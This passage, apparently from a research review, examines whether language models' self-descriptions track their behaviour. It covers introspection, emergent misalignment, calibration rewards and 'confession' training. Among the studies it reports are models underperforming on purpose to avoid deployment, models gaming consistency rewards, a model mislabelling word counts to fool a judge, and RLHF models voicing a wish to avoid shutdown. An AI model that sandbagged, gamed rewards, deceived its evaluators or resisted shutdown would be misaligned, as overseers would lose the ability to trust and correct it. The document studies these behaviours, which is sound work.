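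The researchers call this indirect evidence. They argue that another model trained on the same data would be unlikely to change in the same way, but they don't report training another model on the changed behaviour. The model had also been trained to predict itself before its behaviour changed. Ordinary assistants haven't had this training, and without it the models in this study were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an assistant's everyday self-descriptions would keep up with the changes RLHF makes to its behaviour.

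### Naming a habit that nobody described

*Tell me about yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that question because its models were not trained to predict their own behaviour. They learned a habit from examples and could then describe it. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated Betley and colleagues' three experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025).

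The model learns to prefer gambles in one experiment and to write code with security flaws in another. In the third, it plays a game called Make Me Say, in which it must get a person to say a word such as "ring" without using the word or revealing its aim. The researchers then ask questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" or have the model pick its target word from a list.

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small a change could produce an accurate self-description. They used low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights whose size depends on a number called the rank. They also trained a single vector and added it to the model's activations, as in concept injection. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour.

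| Change to the model | Gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One added vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A fixed vector that pushes the model towards risk could make it choose a gamble when offered one, and say "risk" when asked for its preference. The report would be true because the vector causes both the report and the behaviour. It would even be grounded in Lindsey's sense, since removing the vector would remove both. But the model wouldn't need to observe its own choices, and the vector holds no record of them.

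The vectors for gambling and for insecure code pointed in unrelated directions. When Bozoukov and colleagues used the vector from one setting and asked about the other, only 10–22% of answers described the target behaviour. They found no sign of a self-awareness component that works across habits, and they suggest that the models may be adopting context-specific "self-aware personas".

Their published scores cover only the self-descriptions, so they don't show how strongly each vector changed the choices or the code. The questions can also reveal part of the answer. In one, the model is told that it has been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and is asked which way.

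### Misaligned, then realigned

A model's self-description might follow one change in its behaviour but not the next. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made models misaligned and then realigned them. They used emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects.

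They used supervised fine-tuning to train three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. After each stage, they asked the model whether it was good or evil, harmless or harmful, and so on. The model answered some questions by giving a number or choosing between two words. In another format, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for a trait.

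A separate GPT-4.1 judged the models' answers to 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The scores below run from 0 (harmless) to 1 and are averages over the three model sizes. Before any of this training, the models' average harmfulness was 0.07 and their self-ratings were also near zero.

| Training data | Measure | After bad examples | After corrected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 |
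| Trivia | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code | Harmfulness | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code | Self-rated harmfulness | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Self-ratings rose and fell with behaviour, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models. But after correction, the trivia models' self-ratings fell by more than three-quarters, while their harmfulness fell by only about two-fifths. The largest model's harmfulness dropped from 0.80 to 0.18, but the smaller ones kept giving harmful answers after they had largely stopped describing themselves as harmful.

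The model's self-description improved before its behaviour did, whereas an outdated self-description would have lagged behind. This is the worse error for anyone who hopes to monitor safety training by asking the model, because the model's answers indicate safe behaviour too early.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues took ten answers to each harmful prompt and counted only the worst. A model that gave a harmful answer 10% of the time would give at least one harmful answer in ten tries on about 65% of prompts. Its self-report of being mostly harmless could therefore be accurate even though it scored badly.

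The paper acknowledges that models trained on bad examples may simply learn to describe themselves as bad. The training could instil a villainous character that produces both the model's conduct and its self-description, and the corrected examples could then weaken that character. The experiment can't distinguish this from a model assessing its own conduct, because no outsider tried to predict the same ratings.

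### When the old explanation is wrong

A broad trait such as "harmful" is easy to guess. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, asked for something more specific, namely how a model's answer to a particular question would change if they removed one part of the prompt. They tested this on three tasks, mainly with Qwen3-8B:

- In Hint-MMLU, the prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a hint such as "Hint: A".
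- In AITA, the model judges who is in the wrong in a story from Reddit, and a system prompt presents the story in the first or third person.
- In the refusal task, a system prompt gives the user a role, such as a sex-education teacher, which may affect whether the model complies with a request.

They ran the starting model with and without the hint or system prompt, recorded both answers and turned them into explanations. They then trained the model on these explanations by supervised fine-tuning. The labels stayed fixed, so as training altered the model's behaviour, some of them became false. The paper's illustration is a question with the hint "A":

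| | Answer with the hint | Answer without the hint | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | A | B | Without the hint, the answer would change to B |
| Trained model | B | B | Without the hint, the answer would stay B |

The training label for such a question is that the answer would change, which was true of the starting model but is no longer true. A model that had only learned to imitate its labels would repeat it. In the illustration, the trained model instead reports that its answer would stay the same, which is correct for its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

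On held-out questions where the old and current explanations differed, the trained model's explanation followed its current behaviour in 79% of cases on Hint-MMLU, 82% on AITA and 63% on refusals. Overall accuracy would not have shown this. On Hint-MMLU, both answers stayed the same for about four questions in five, so a model that perfectly repeated the old explanations would still have described its current behaviour correctly about 80% of the time.

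Without training on explanations, the starting model gave correct ones only 14–18% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt. Unlike in Betley's experiment, the model had to learn this kind of report.

### The penalty on drift

The result depended on a penalty for changing behaviour. The training minimised

−log p(old explanation) + λ × KL(starting model's answers ‖ current model's answers)

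where λ sets how strongly the penalty holds the answers in place. It resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, although here it acts only on the ordinary answers, while the explanations have their own term.

Without the penalty, the model instead explained its starting behaviour better than its current behaviour. Its answers also drifted much further. On Hint-MMLU, agreement with the starting model's pair of answers settled at about 86% during training with the penalty and about 54% without it. The coupling appeared even with a very weak penalty, once λ reached about 0.005.

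Guo and colleagues suspected that the coupling requires labels that stay mostly true of the current model throughout training. To test this, they rewrote the labels at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. The coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched. At 60% or below, the explanations became poor descriptions of both the old and the current behaviour. The model's agreement with its starting behaviour stayed near 50% across these runs, so how well the labels matched its current behaviour mattered more than how close it was to the starting model.

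The 70% figure depends on the learning rate. The researchers had to use a rate five times their usual one, because at the usual rate even many false labels did little damage. Another experiment also fits poorly with a 70% threshold. The researchers replaced Qwen's explanation labels with labels from a Llama model, which matched the starting Qwen's on only 53% of questions. The trained Qwen still explained its own current behaviour better than that of the starting Qwen or Llama, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama's mistakes about Qwen may do less harm than random ones, but the study doesn't establish this.

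Higher learning rates produced the clearest contrary result. The model became less accurate at explaining both its current and its old behaviour, but its advantage on current behaviour grew. Higher rates also moved the model further from its starting behaviour, which should have made the labels less true and weakened the coupling.

Part of that growth could come simply from the two explanations differing on more questions. The advantage equals the share of questions on which they differ, multiplied by how much more often the model follows the current explanation than the old one on those questions. For example, if the model follows the current explanation 79% of the time and the old one 21%, the advantage is 8.7 percentage points when the two differ on 15% of questions and 17.4 when they differ on 30%. But this can't explain why the coupling persisted through so much drift, and Guo and colleagues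 leave that question open.

The coupling also depended on the size of the change to the weights. With low-rank adapters, it appeared only at rank 96 and above, whereas Bozoukov and colleagues needed only rank 1 to get a model to describe a trait correctly. A constant push can make a model say "risk", but it can't make the model identify which of a thousand answers depends on a hint, because that varies from answer to answer.

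### One computation for the answer and the report

Guo and colleagues propose that when the trained model explains an answer, it reuses the computation that produced the answer. They tested this with activation patching, using two questions with the same hint. Removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied activations from one question's run into the other's at many combinations of layer and token, and measured how much each copy changed the answer and how much it changed the explanation.

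In the model trained with the penalty, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so the places that mattered for the answer also mattered for the explanation. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without it and 0.20 in the starting model. This is good evidence that training linked the answer and the explanation, though the network could still use different information for each at the same locations.

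The evidence is weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, which is the answer the explanation has to name. For that answer, the correlation appeared when the researchers copied activations in one direction but not in the other. They have no explanation for the difference.

A test with nonsense questions gives more direct support. The researchers invented questions about things such as "pseudoalloy microphases" and, alongside the usual training on Hint-MMLU explanations, trained the model on the answers but not on any explanations for them. The model still explained its behaviour correctly on 90.5% of the nonsense questions it had trained on and 79.8% of new ones.

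The second figure, 79.8%, comes from new questions that have no right answers. The model followed the hint, which the researchers had picked at random from four options, so someone who knew this could say "the answer would change" every time and be right on about 75% of questions. But the explanation must also name the answer the model would give without the hint, and picking one of the other three options at random would lower the score to about 25%. To reach 79.8%, the model needed information about its own arbitrary choices, which can't be found in any textbook.

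The model's explanations also kept matching its behaviour when the researchers mixed in more ordinary training data, including real chat logs, warm and empathetic replies, and blunt refusals of harmful requests, even though each of these changed how the model behaved on the original task. However, the researchers were training the model on explanations at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer taught a model to explain itself first and ran RLHF afterwards.

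### Inference from a trained-in character

A persona learned in training could also produce many of these results without the model inspecting itself. If fine-tuning teaches the model that it is playing a gambler or a villain, the model can infer that a gambler would call itself a risk-taker and a villain would call itself evil.

Cross-prediction is some evidence against this explanation when the behaviour is irregular. "I tend to follow hints" gives the same prediction for every question, so a model couldn't use it to work out which of its answers would change or what they would change to. Guo and colleagues also trained an outsider, a fresh copy of the same starting model, on the trained model's current answers and explanations. The outsider explained the trained model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the trained model itself. The trained model did better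 even though its only labels were outdated ones about its former self, while the outsider's were correct and up to date. A description of character that both could learn from examples wouldn't give the trained model this advantage.

For a broad trait, cross-prediction tells us much less. Anyone who sees ten of a model's gambles will call it risk-seeking, so an outsider would probably match the model's self-description whether or not the model inspects itself. Even if the model did better than the outsider, that wouldn't prove it inspects itself, because it might have learned its character in more detail than the outsider did, and cross-prediction doesn't show how the model got its information.

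Results are poor when researchers apply such controls to untrained self-descriptions. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models from six laboratories how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure or lie. The count of 12 treats versions with and without reasoning as separate models. Blandfort and Pawar measured the actual rates in different situations and correlated them with each kind of prediction, averaging the correlations over nine evaluations.

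| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' accounts of themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

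Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as asking it about itself. Averages over other models have an unfair advantage because averaging cancels out individual errors, but a comparison without averaging gave a similar result. Each model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models.

The models did have something to know about themselves, since Blandfort and Pawar estimate that up to 97% of the reliable variation in some evaluations was specific to the model. The frontier models did not do detectably better than the smaller ones, though the uncertainty is too wide to exclude a small improvement.

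The one consistent effect of the word "you" was on harmful behaviours, where models predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Preference training might have taught them to favour themselves in this way, but the study compares finished assistants, so its results can't establish the cause. The predictions seem to come from the assistant persona, which combines a general idea of how AI systems behave with a more favourable view when the system is "me".

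These findings conflict less with those of Binder and Guo than they first appear to. A model can compute its answer to one question and then report a property of that answer, but it can't compute in one run how often it would give way across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of the network represents such a rate. When they fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour, the models got better at the particular predictions they had trained on. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

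### Reinforcement learning and the missing test

All the training described so far was supervised fine-tuning or a method that the provider doesn't disclose. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The supervised version learned to imitate recipes that used substitutes for these ingredients, while the reinforcement learning version got a higher reward the more of the five it left out. Neither method's training included a statement of the rule.

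| Measure | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists that omit all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it names as ones it avoids (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Lists for a traditional chef that include at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |

Both models learned the rule but almost never stated it. Reinforcement learning had the stronger effect. This surprised Agarwal, who had expected a model that had to work out why it was rewarded to be better at reporting the rule.

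However, the drop from 0.48 isn't a loss of self-knowledge, because the untrained model had no such rule and could name a banned ingredient only by chance. The last row of the table suggests that the trained models scored poorly because they had become less likely to write "garlic" in any context, even when describing what a chef would use, and so tended not to name it when listing the ingredients they avoid. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description to the supervised training didn't raise the score.

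In another test, Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, and its answers matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time. Guessing from each ingredient's average rate would match 77.4% of the time. He concludes that the model still has access to the rule and fails only when it must list its constraints. But only 19% of the recipes in this test left out garlic, and a model that almost always leaves out all five ingredients would omit it far more often. It is therefore unclear whether the result applies to the models in the table.

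Agarwal's reward came from a program that looked for five words, not from people's preferences. None of these studies changed a model's behaviour through RLHF and then checked its self-descriptions. The difference could matter a great deal. In the supervised experiments, the new training contained nothing about the model itself, so its self-description could change with its behaviour. Preference data for assistants, however, may well include questions such as "Are you always honest?", which raters judge by the answer alone. Training on those ratings could keep a self-description the same while the behaviour changes, or improve the description while the behaviour stays the same.

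## Training a model to report on itself

Some researchers have trained models to report on themselves and rewarded them for accuracy, to avoid rewarding self-descriptions just for pleasing raters. Most of them replace human preferences with an answer key or a record of the model's own behaviour, so their methods aren't RLHF. Their experiments still show how training can change self-reports when the reward depends on accuracy. In several of them, the wording of the reports improved much more than the model's ability to monitor itself.

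### A score that pays for true confidence

A reward for stated confidence has to be highest, on average, when the model states its confidence honestly, and a simple penalty can fail to meet this requirement. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right, and its penalty is the distance between its stated confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average penalty is 0.42 if the model says 0.7 but only 0.30 if it says 1.0, so training with this penalty teaches the model to exaggerate its confidence.

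Squaring the distance removes the problem. With q as the stated confidence and a as the outcome, the Brier penalty is

(q − a)²

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty at a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

For a true chance p, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to

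(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when the model states its true chance. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

The stated number has no effect on the second term, but the choice of answer does. A model that deliberately answers wrongly and states a confidence of 0 pays no penalty at all, which beats 0.21. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

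reward = a − (q − a)²

If the model states its true chance p of being right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.49 on average and a deliberately wrong one earns 0, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that this works for a class of bounded scoring rules. It can fail for the logarithmic score, another proper rule, because its penalties have no limit. At a 50% chance, adding the logarithmic score to the point for correctness gives an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer, which earns 0, is again the better choice.

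Even a proper scoring rule doesn't require self-knowledge. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones gets its best expected score by stating its average accuracy every time.

### Better numbers or better monitoring

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. One version got the combined reward and wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence as a number. Another got a reward only for correctness. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

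| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other tests | AUROC, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, token probability of the answer | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
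| Combined reward, stated | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 is better evidence of self-knowledge than the headline result, the fall in calibration error to 0.03. A model that said 0.62 every time would have had an even lower calibration error, and its Brier score would have been 0.24, not far from the trained model's 0.21. But its AUROC would have stayed at 0.50.

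That rise may not reflect new monitoring. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of the model trained only for correctness was useless for finding its mistakes, but the probabilities of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72. That model therefore already had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and the combined reward may mainly have connected this information to the stated confidence, as when the silent tracker becomes the self-monitor.

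On the six other tests, the trained reports did better than token probabilities, 0.68 against 0.60, so they seem to reflect something more than those probabilities. That could be the written reasoning, which an outsider can also read. The separate classifier, a rough version of that outsider, started from the same base model and learned to predict from each question and solution whether the answer was right. It reached only 0.58 on new tests, but it was judging a different model's answers and couldn't reason before it judged. In a second experiment, with training on maths, a classifier of this kind reached 0.78 on maths, while the model with the combined reward reached 0.67. This suggests that a careful reader can find many mistakes in a solution without access to the model that wrote it.

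A reward of this kind also does not reliably improve discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that AUROC fell.

Supervised fine-tuning gives similarly mixed results. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) had models attempt competition maths problems and marked the attempts automatically. They then trained the models on the correct solutions as examples of good reasoning, and on every attempt followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" and the true answer, "yes" or "no". They repeated this for three rounds and measured confidence as the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

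| Model and test | AUROC, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, competition maths | 0.727 → 0.797 | 0.196 → 0.131 |
| Qwen-3-8B, school maths | 0.654 → 0.722 | 0.215 → 0.364 |
| Llama-3-3B, competition maths | 0.555 → 0.568 | 0.376 → 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B, programming | 0.551 → 0.538 | 0.398 → 0.113 (both after temperature scaling) |

In school maths, which Qwen hadn't trained on, it became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but its confidence moved further from its true accuracy (second row). The Llama models became better calibrated (last two rows), but they hardly improved at telling right answers from wrong ones, or got slightly worse. Judging by calibration alone would therefore make the second row a failure and the last two successes. Llama-3-3B solved only 8.6% of the competition problems, so it could reduce its calibration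 error simply by answering "no" more often. A constant confidence of 0.086 would have given it a Brier score of 0.078, better than the 0.097 it achieved.

### Asking in a separate conversation

In both experiments, the models could see their answers when they judged them. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put the two questions in separate conversations. In one, the model answers a trivia question. In the other, it says whether it knows the answer, without having written one. The reward depends on the pair:

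| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the model has a chance p of answering correctly, "yes" earns an average reward of 2p and "no" always earns 1, so "yes" earns a higher average reward when p is above one half. Deliberately giving a wrong answer never increases the reward, because a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one whether the model says "yes" or "no".

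The training method is an evolution strategy. It makes many copies of the model, adds small random changes to the weights of each, and scores them on both questions. It then moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well and repeats the process. The score covers a copy's behaviour across both conversations, and the method doesn't require calculating how each weight contributed to it.

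Park and colleagues measured sensitivity as d′, counting "yes" as a hit when the model's separate answer was right and as a false alarm when it was wrong. Raw agreement can overstate how well an overconfident model predicts its own performance. Gemini 3 Flash had a d′ of 0.68. Its claims matched its performance 90.7% of the time, but always saying "yes" would have matched 92.7% of the time, because it answered that share of the questions correctly.

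Training raised d′ from 0.29 to 1.02 in Qwen2.5 3B and from 0.04 to 0.92 in Gemma3 4B. Both models also became more accurate, so part of the increase may come from having different answers to judge. This is less of a concern for Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9% while its d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93. After training, the probability of "yes" also ranked known questions above unknown ones more reliably, with an AUROC of about 0.75 in all three Qwen sizes. A change in the response criterion alone would not have changed that ranking.

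The improvement carried over to a prompt not used in training, which told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. After training, Qwen2.5 3B's choice to answer or decline matched its separately tested knowledge 78.1% of the time, up from 59.9%.

The most informative test resembles the Moldovan village example, in which a model learns a fact that still sounds obscure. Park and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about invented events, and it then got 51.6% right. It could barely tell which ones it knew (d′ = 0.20). They then trained its self-reports on ordinary trivia only, and d′ on the invented events rose to 0.65. Because the events were invented, no fact about the real world could have helped the model tell which answers it knew. A habit of doubting obscure subjects wouldn't have helped much either, since every event was equally unknown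 before the training.

The model could still take a shortcut by judging whether a question looks familiar, since it may recognise a question from the training set even if it has forgotten the answer. Training it on some of the questions without their answers would show whether it reports knowledge or only familiarity. Even so, of these methods, this one gives the strongest evidence that training a model to report on itself can improve its use of information about itself.

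### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

A model can also be trained to make its words match its own confidence, even where that confidence is misplaced. This differs from training against an answer key, which aims to make the confidence itself accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had a model give a number for its confidence in each sentence it wrote. They compared the number with how consistently the model made the same claim across repeated answers. The largest part of the reward was for a close match, and smaller parts were for accuracy, calibration and format.

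They then added a second layer. The model also predicts the share F of its sentences whose numbers match. If its prediction is F̂, its self-assessment scores

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

When an answer's match is better than its group's average, the training multiplies that part of the signal by 1 + Z, so the answer counts for more if the model also judged correctly how honest its numbers were.

The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset and tested on ten datasets, including maths and science. They scored the match from 0 to 1.

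| Model | Before training | Match reward only | With self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

Self-assessment mainly improved how well Qwen's training transferred to a new dataset. With the match reward alone, Qwen scored 0.75 on the trivia dataset it had trained on but 0.20 on a dataset about hallucinations, apparently because it had learned which numbers suit trivia questions. With self-assessment, it scored 0.85 on the trivia dataset and 0.82 on the hallucination dataset.

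It is less clear that self-assessment caused the improvement. The multiplier is 2 for a perfect prediction and 1.75 for one that misses by 0.5, so the method also gives the match reward nearly double weight on good answers. A fixed multiplier of about 1.9 would be the natural comparison. Liu and colleagues report that self-assessment improved steadily during training, but caution that this isn't the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

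A reward for consistency also can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Under this reward, a model that gives the same wrong date for a battle in every sample should state high confidence in that date. Its stated confidence then accurately reflects the model's state but is a poor guide to whether the date is right.

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, go further and use no outside check. Their models invent tasks that they consider feasible or infeasible for themselves, then judge each task's feasibility eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority. Because it doesn't depend on whether the model can do the task, a model that called everything feasible would earn the maximum reward.

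After 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's later judgements matched its original ones 43.0% of the time, up from 33.6%. The paper describes this as a gain of 28%, which is the relative increase; the absolute increase is about 9 percentage points. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 7 points to 63.1%. Because the labels in that set are the same for every model, the score measures whether a model recognises unanswerable questions, not whether it knows its own limits.

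Kale and Dhami also saw the models begin to game the reward by writing tasks that were very easy or very hard, or by using phrases that made agreement certain. For example, a text-only model can be sure that it can't generate an image. The researchers filtered out such tasks, but the reward still favours agreement over truth.

### Learning to say "wait"

A model can learn the outward signs of self-monitoring from examples. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) ask models a practical question, such as how to calculate a probability, and add a vector for an unrelated topic to the activations at every token. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes drifts into the unrelated topic, writes something like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and starts again. It did so in 7.4% of answers, and in 3.8% of all answers the last attempt was better than the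 first.

To see whether training could teach this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples in which an assistant goes off topic, says so and recovers. They trained the model only on the recovery, so that it wouldn't learn to go off topic. The more of these examples they trained it on, the more often it restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that led to a better answer didn't change.

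Two details weaken the popular reading that the model learned to say the phrase without learning to monitor itself, though the result is compatible with it. First, successful corrections became more common overall, because the model tried more often. Second, the steering continued throughout the second attempt, which could limit the quality of that attempt however good the monitoring was. In the 70B model, about half of the restarts succeeded under steering, compared with about 95% when McKenzie and colleagues copied the off-topic openings into an unsteered conversation.

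The share of successful restarts is also a poor measure of whether the model restarts at the right time. The researchers set the steering so that first attempts averaged only 30 points out of 100, so even a restart at a random moment had plenty of room to improve the score. The rate of false alarms, such as restarts in answers that never left the topic, would be more informative. McKenzie and colleagues treat the experiment as a test of a single method and suggest training under active steering as the next step.

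The copied openings also show that a restart requires little introspection. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of these conversations, more often than the steered model did in the matched comparison. Reading the off-topic text was enough to trigger the phrase, so the restart fails Lindsey's internality test.

### Moving the state

The most direct way to test whether a model is monitoring its internal state or responding to the wording of the text is to change that state while keeping the visible text the same. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 directions in the 70B model whose activity differs between on-topic and off-topic answers. Holding these directions at zero lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while doing the same to random directions with similar activity did not lower it. The 26 directions therefore contribute to the restarts, although they may only encode how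 well the text fits the question.

The same approach would suit trained confidence reports. A researcher could strengthen the direction for unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found, keep the question and answer fixed, and see whether the stated confidence falls. If it falls further in the trained model than in the untrained one, training has tied the report more closely to that internal state. If it doesn't change, the report must depend on something else. Guo and colleagues used patching to show such a link for explanations, and Macar and colleagues' trained vector improved reports of states that the experimenters themselves had planted.

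The main results for the confidence methods come from model outputs, though Park and colleagues also examined the weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Applying only the largest 10% of the weight changes raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.75, compared with 0.93 after full training. This shows that a small share of the weight changes produced most of the improvement, but not which internal state the reports now depend on.

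### Confessions

Developers have no answer key for most of what they would like a model to admit, such as cutting corners on a task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for such cases. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and gets another for the admission.

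Of these methods, this one is the closest to RLHF, because a learned judge supplies the reward. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those without misbehaviour, so the share of misbehaviour that the model failed to confess is higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth.

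In one example, the task was to write a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. These labels could fool a judge that doesn't count the words. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared confessions before and after a later version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little, since most confessions were already accurate. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to state that it had failed an objective. Before training, the model had more often mentioned the misbehaviour but said it was unsure whether this had occurred. The reports improved, since admissions increased without many more false ones. But a model that raises the right issue unprompted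 already has some of the relevant information, so training may mostly have changed how firmly the model reports it.

This fits OpenAI's explanation that nearly all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If so, training made the model more forthcoming about what it had noticed without helping it notice more. But the claim that the model was confused rather than concealing a mistake is about its internal state, so a probe for the unconfessed mistake would be better evidence than the transcript.

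It is also unclear whether confessing requires self-knowledge, since another model could read the letter and count the words. Barak and colleagues note that the confessing model can draw on the activations from its original answer, which an outside monitor can't. They propose comparing the model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. If it were more accurate about its own, that would be evidence of privileged access. They leave this test for future work.

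### Satisfying the judge

If a model's answers can fool a judge, its confessions presumably can too. This is the human simulator problem again, because training rewards whatever the judge considers honest. The model could learn to admit small, plausible faults and leave out the serious ones.

Barak and colleagues accept that the judge is fallible, but argue that honesty is the easier way to earn the reward. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, the model will learn the trick. But if a false confession also has a 50% chance of fooling its judge, an honest one earns more reward on average if the judge accepts it more than half of the time. An honest confession should easily meet that threshold, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, and checking one admitted fault is simpler than searching for unknown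 ones.

An experiment supports this. OpenAI trained a model on word-count tasks like the letter, with the same weak judge scoring both the answers and the confessions. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers as the model learned to exploit its weaknesses. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

The reply is convincing for faults that leave evidence in the transcript, and a miscounted sentence is an ideal case. It is less convincing when a confession has to explain why the model did something. In one test of deliberate underperformance, the model reads in its prompt that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. Confessions on this test appeared to get worse with training. The model admitted giving wrong answers but often didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider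 most of these cases borderline. The judge can also verify the wrong answer much more easily than the motive in these cases.

The reply gives no reason to expect honest answers to questions such as "Is anything in you like discomfort?", because a judge would find a true answer no easier to verify than a false one.

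## What released assistants say about themselves

Anyone can ask a released assistant about itself, so these self-reports are the easiest to collect. But outsiders have access only to the finished model, which makes the reports the hardest to trace to a cause. Developers can also put questions to earlier checkpoints, and some have published the answers.

### Two early studies

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues used language models to write 154 sets of test questions, which they gave to models of up to 52 billion parameters trained with different amounts of RLHF. Many of the questions gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. More RLHF made the models express stronger political views, for example on gun rights, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's opinions, and RLHF didn't remove this tendency.

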